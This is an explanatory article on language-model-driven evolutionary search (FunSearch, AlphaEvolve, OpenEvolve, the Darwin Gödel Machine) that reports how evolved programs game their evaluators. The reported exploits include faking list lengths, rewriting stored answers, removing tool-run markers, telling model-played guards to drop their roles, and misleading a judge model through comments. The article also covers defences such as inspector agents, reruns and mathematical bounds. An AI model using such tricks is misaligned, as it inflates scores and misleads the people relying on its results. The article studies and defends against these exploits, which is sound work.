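FunSearch became known for its work on the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, without choosing three on a line. A line may leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other. FunSearch's programs give each point a priority, and a fixed routine adds points from highest priority to lowest, skipping any that would complete a line. The order affects the size of the resulting set. In four dimensions, taking the points in numerical order gives a set of 16, while the largest possible set has 20.

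People can read such a program, which helped the researchers improve the search. Dharna and colleagues recount that, while working on a variant of the problem, the researchers noticed that a high-scoring function depended on each coordinate's position only through its remainder when divided by 4. This pointed to a symmetry in the solution. The researchers restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and soon found much larger ones, which led to the biggest improvement in the known lower bound in 20 years.

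FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve, its successor, edits whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They usually had it evolve programs that search for a construction instead of building one directly. Each program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best construction so far, and was scored on the quality of what it found. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a search through millions of constructions that took little compute.

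### What a single edit can change

A random mutation can cross a gap in the score only by luck. In the earlier example of a 100-bit string with a gap of five bits, crossing it took 26 billion evaluations on average. A language model can replace one method with another in a single edit, no matter how many characters change. If it proposes the right replacement once in every 1,000 edits, the search needs about 1,000 evaluations to cross the gap. But if the model almost never proposes an idea, the search is unlikely to find it, even when the change is only a few characters long.

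What the model proposes depends partly on its instructions. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of q² points. A set is Nikodym if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then reran the experiment and told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually it matched the full figure. For q = 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^1.5 is about a million. The evaluator had not changed, so the hint presumably made the model propose different kinds of construction.

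Searching among programs also favours regular solutions. Suppose the task is to connect 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. The best network has 175 of the 1,225 possible links, and a search that adds and removes single links can easily get stuck on an irregular network. But a short program can describe the best network, and many different programs can produce it. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs may therefore favour simplicity. If so, it would also favour exploits that take one line of code.

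A stronger language model usually makes better edits, but using only strong models was not always best. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it beat the published record at a cost of a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions. Some searches did better when they occasionally used a weaker model, possibly because its suggestions were more varied.

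### Exploits that depend on knowing how code works

Language models' edits draw on extensive programming knowledge, so they can also produce exploits that random changes rarely would. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. One reported a program that defined its own list type and redefined its length, so an evaluator that checked the length would get a misleading answer. Other programs returned an unexpected type of value that caused the evaluator to give a high score.

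FunSearch produced similar programs. Alexander Novikov, one of its researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about programs that returned complex numbers when the scoring code expected ordinary ones, and others that triggered special cases by returning lists of identical values. In another case, a program found where the computer stored the correct answer and altered it to make it easier to match. Tampering with answers does not require a language model, since GenProg once evolved a program that deleted its answer files. But finding and rewriting a stored answer takes several pieces of code that work together, which random edits are much less likely to produce.

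Other exploits manipulate language models inside the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues set AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle in which three guards lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules. The evolved program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening one of three doors, and cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would always lead to the top prize of $110 if the guards followed their rules, but they earned only $83 on average because the models could not follow the complicated wording. Later programs used simpler wording, then told the guards to abandon their roles and answer truthfully, which earned the full $110. The researchers wanted a solution to the puzzle, but the score also rewarded wording that could control a weak model.

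ACES, a system built by Pourcel and colleagues, used two language models to generate programming puzzles. One wrote each puzzle, and the other labeled it with the skills it required, from a list of ten. A version of MAP-Elites then filed the puzzle in an archive under that combination of skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that said a puzzle needed advanced skills, although the code was simple and unrelated to them. The second model labeled the puzzles with those skills anyway, so the archive filled with puzzles that appeared varied but were not.

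Dharna and colleagues describe this as the generator lying, but the generator may simply have restated in its comments the skills the system had given it as targets, while the archive kept the puzzles that the judge accepted because of their comments. Pourcel and colleagues solved the problem by showing the judge only the code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, writing and running code. In each round, an agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also used the system to try to fix a fault in which the underlying model made up a tool's output instead of running the tool. They inserted special markers whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that it had imitated a tool run. The best possible score was 2.

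One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault, while another scored a perfect 2 without fixing it. The check relied on the markers, so it could detect nothing if an agent removed them. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, but report that exploits were more common when agents could see it.

### How one inflated score spreads

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in a task to find a fast schedule for 300 database transactions. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three of them, and the evaluator gave it about five times the score of an honest solution. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the same score.

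The usual way of choosing parents explains how this can happen. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) lists the settings of OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve divides the population into five groups, called islands, with up to five programs each. It chooses a parent from the top 20 per cent by score, which is a single program in a group of five, 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise it chooses from the rest.

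Suppose one program in a group gains an exploit that scores higher than any legitimate program can. That program immediately becomes the parent of 70 per cent of the edits. Most edits change some other part of the program, so the child keeps the exploit, ties for first place and replaces a legitimate program. The exploit fills the group after about five edits on average if every child keeps it, or about ten if half do. A legitimate edit that improves a program's score by 2 per cent is then useless, because the score is still far below the exploit's. OpenEvolve also copies the best programs to neighbouring islands after every 50 candidates, which can spread the exploit to the whole population.

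Running the search many times and keeping the best result makes the problem worse. In the transaction task, the best program was an exploit in only 3 of 120 runs, or one in 40. At that rate, the chance that a batch of 40 runs contains at least one exploit is

1 − (39/40)⁴⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

An exploit that scores five times as much as honest work would then be the program the user receives.

### Ways to check candidates

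Exact verification protects best against exploits, but it has to cover the whole requirement. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that checked a condition only at selected points. For example, the function cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number but −1 halfway between them, so an evaluator that tests only whole numbers would accept it as always positive.

The researchers went much further with a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction in three dimensions, and then a second AI system, Deep Think, proved a formula for its size. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into code that the proof checker Lean could verify. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand.

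A simple mathematical limit can expose an impossible score. In a common test problem, a program must place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles cannot overlap, so their total area is at most 1. The sum of their radii therefore cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues ran some searches without a check for exploits and got scores above ten billion, which this limit would have ruled out. The limit would not catch a program that falsely reported 2.64, just above the best known result.

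Testing programs on cases the search never used can show how far an improvement extends. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve cover an n by n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible while leaving exactly one square empty in every row and column. They asked for a method that worked for every n but scored it only when n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best answer for all those sizes, such as 45 tiles for a 36 by 36 grid, where an easy construction uses 70. Its results on other sizes were inconsistent.

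The Darwin Gödel Machine passed a similar test. In 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On a different collection, Polyglot, the resulting agent solved 28.9 per cent of tasks, compared with the original's 14.2 per cent. An agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 per cent. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that AlphaEvolve's improvements carried over only partly to new data. Testing on new cases does not reveal an exploit that gets past the evaluator on every case, such as a list that returns a false length.

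In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, a language model read each mathematician's problem and evaluator before the search began and looked for weaknesses that had led to exploits before. A short trial also let the mathematicians inspect some first results. Bäuerle and colleagues consider these checks useful, but exploits still often appeared during the searches. One mathematician said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study did not compare experiments with and without the checks, so it cannot show how many exploits they prevented.

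Ishibashi and colleagues tested a system, Vesper, that inspects programs during the search. A coding agent edits the programs, and a second agent reads each new one and rejects it if it exploits the evaluator. Rejected programs never become parents. When the stronger of two models wrote the programs, the second agent rejected about 8 per cent of them in one setting and 17 per cent in another. It rejected none of the weaker model's programs. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but they compared only two models on the circle-packing problem.

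| Model writing the programs | Best valid score with inspection | Best valid score without inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, no access to past results | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger model, access to past results | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Weaker model, no access to past results | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| Weaker model, access to past results | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Inspection kept impossible scores from winning, but it never raised the best valid score. For the searches without inspection, the researchers discarded all scores above 3 at the end. Valid programs had apparently kept improving despite the exploits, perhaps because the population was divided into islands. Each result is the best of only two runs, so the lower scores with inspection may be due to chance. The paper also does not report how often the inspector rejected a valid program.

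Oved and colleagues reran a program only when it would become the new best, which took about six reruns per search instead of 200. Rerunning revealed the schedules that omitted most transactions, but it was not enough for Cloudcast, a task where the goal is to find a cheap way to send data between computing centres. Some programs supplied false prices for the network connections, and the simulator used those prices on every run. The researchers had to compare the prices with the original network to detect this.

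### Evolution compared with independent sampling

A simpler alternative is to ask the language model for many separate solutions and keep the best. If this works as well, selection and inheritance add little. Earlier comparisons usually gave both methods the same number of candidates, but Oved and colleagues point out that an evolved candidate costs much more, because the model has to read the program it is editing and some earlier ones. Each evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Each independent attempt started from the task description alone and used about 4,000 to 6,000. On average, one evolved candidate cost as much as nearly six independent attempts.

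The team compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. They gave evolution and sampling the same number of tokens and removed the exploits they had found. They then repeated parts of the experiment with two other language models. The table shows how far evolution led sampling, as a range across the three methods.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
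|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% | not tested |
| Cloudcast | −1 to 5% | not tested | 53 to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2 to 4% | not tested | 15 to 25% |
| Serving a language model | less than 1% | not tested | 6 to 15% |

With GPT-5 mini, the gap between evolution and sampling was 5 per cent or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and sampling was slightly ahead in one of those. Evolution had a larger lead only on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that editing keeps helping there because a good arrangement can improve in many small steps.

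The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash weaken any general claim that sampling is nearly as good as evolution. Evolution led by an average of 30 per cent with that model, but by only 7 per cent with GPT-5 mini. On Cloudcast, changing the language model turned a negligible lead into a very large one. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favoured sampling, because it ended when the independent attempts ran out, about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary runs, while evolution's scores were still rising. By then, doubling the number of independent attempts had improved sampling's results by less than 4 per cent on every task, and by less than 1.5 per cent on four of them.

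A lead of a few per cent can also matter more than it sounds. In the problem with 26 circles, AlphaEvolve's score of 2.6358 beat the best human result, 2.6340, by less than 0.1 per cent. A method that falls 1 per cent short will not set a record, although its solution may be good enough for an engineer.

How the budget is counted also affects comparisons between evolutionary methods. With the same language model and a budget of 40 million tokens, OpenEvolve tested 1,510 programs and reached 2.541 on the circle problem. Vesper, whose agents could run and correct their code before submitting it, tested 452 and reached 2.636. It used more than three times as many tokens per program. This suggests that careful work on each candidate can matter more than many generations, though the two systems also differed in other ways.

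There is better evidence that the Darwin Gödel Machine benefits from its archive of earlier agents. Zhang and colleagues found that the full system did better on both collections of programming tasks than a version that always modified its latest working agent. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. These results support keeping weaker candidates because they can lead to better ones, but the experiment did not include a comparison with independent sampling on the same budget.

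### What these searches have discovered

If mathematicians have checked a construction separately, weaknesses in the evaluator do not cast doubt on it. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists FunSearch's cap sets and its better rules for packing items into bins among the first results that language models helped to find on open problems. AlphaEvolve later improved methods for multiplying matrices of complex numbers and raised a lower bound on the kissing number, the greatest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size.

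Of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most and improved several. Some improvements were small. Its three-dimensional Kakeya sets have at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, where p is a prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, this is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The two largest terms were already known, so the improvement lies only in what comes after them. Georgiev and colleagues believe that more traditional methods could probably have found some of their results. They see AlphaEvolve's main advantage as scale, since preparing a new problem usually took a few hours at most.

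They also found that it worked best on problems that needed the right combination of known ideas, and that advice from experts in the field almost always helped. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, its first promising construction used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The mathematicians replaced them with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and obtained a better bound than any previously known.
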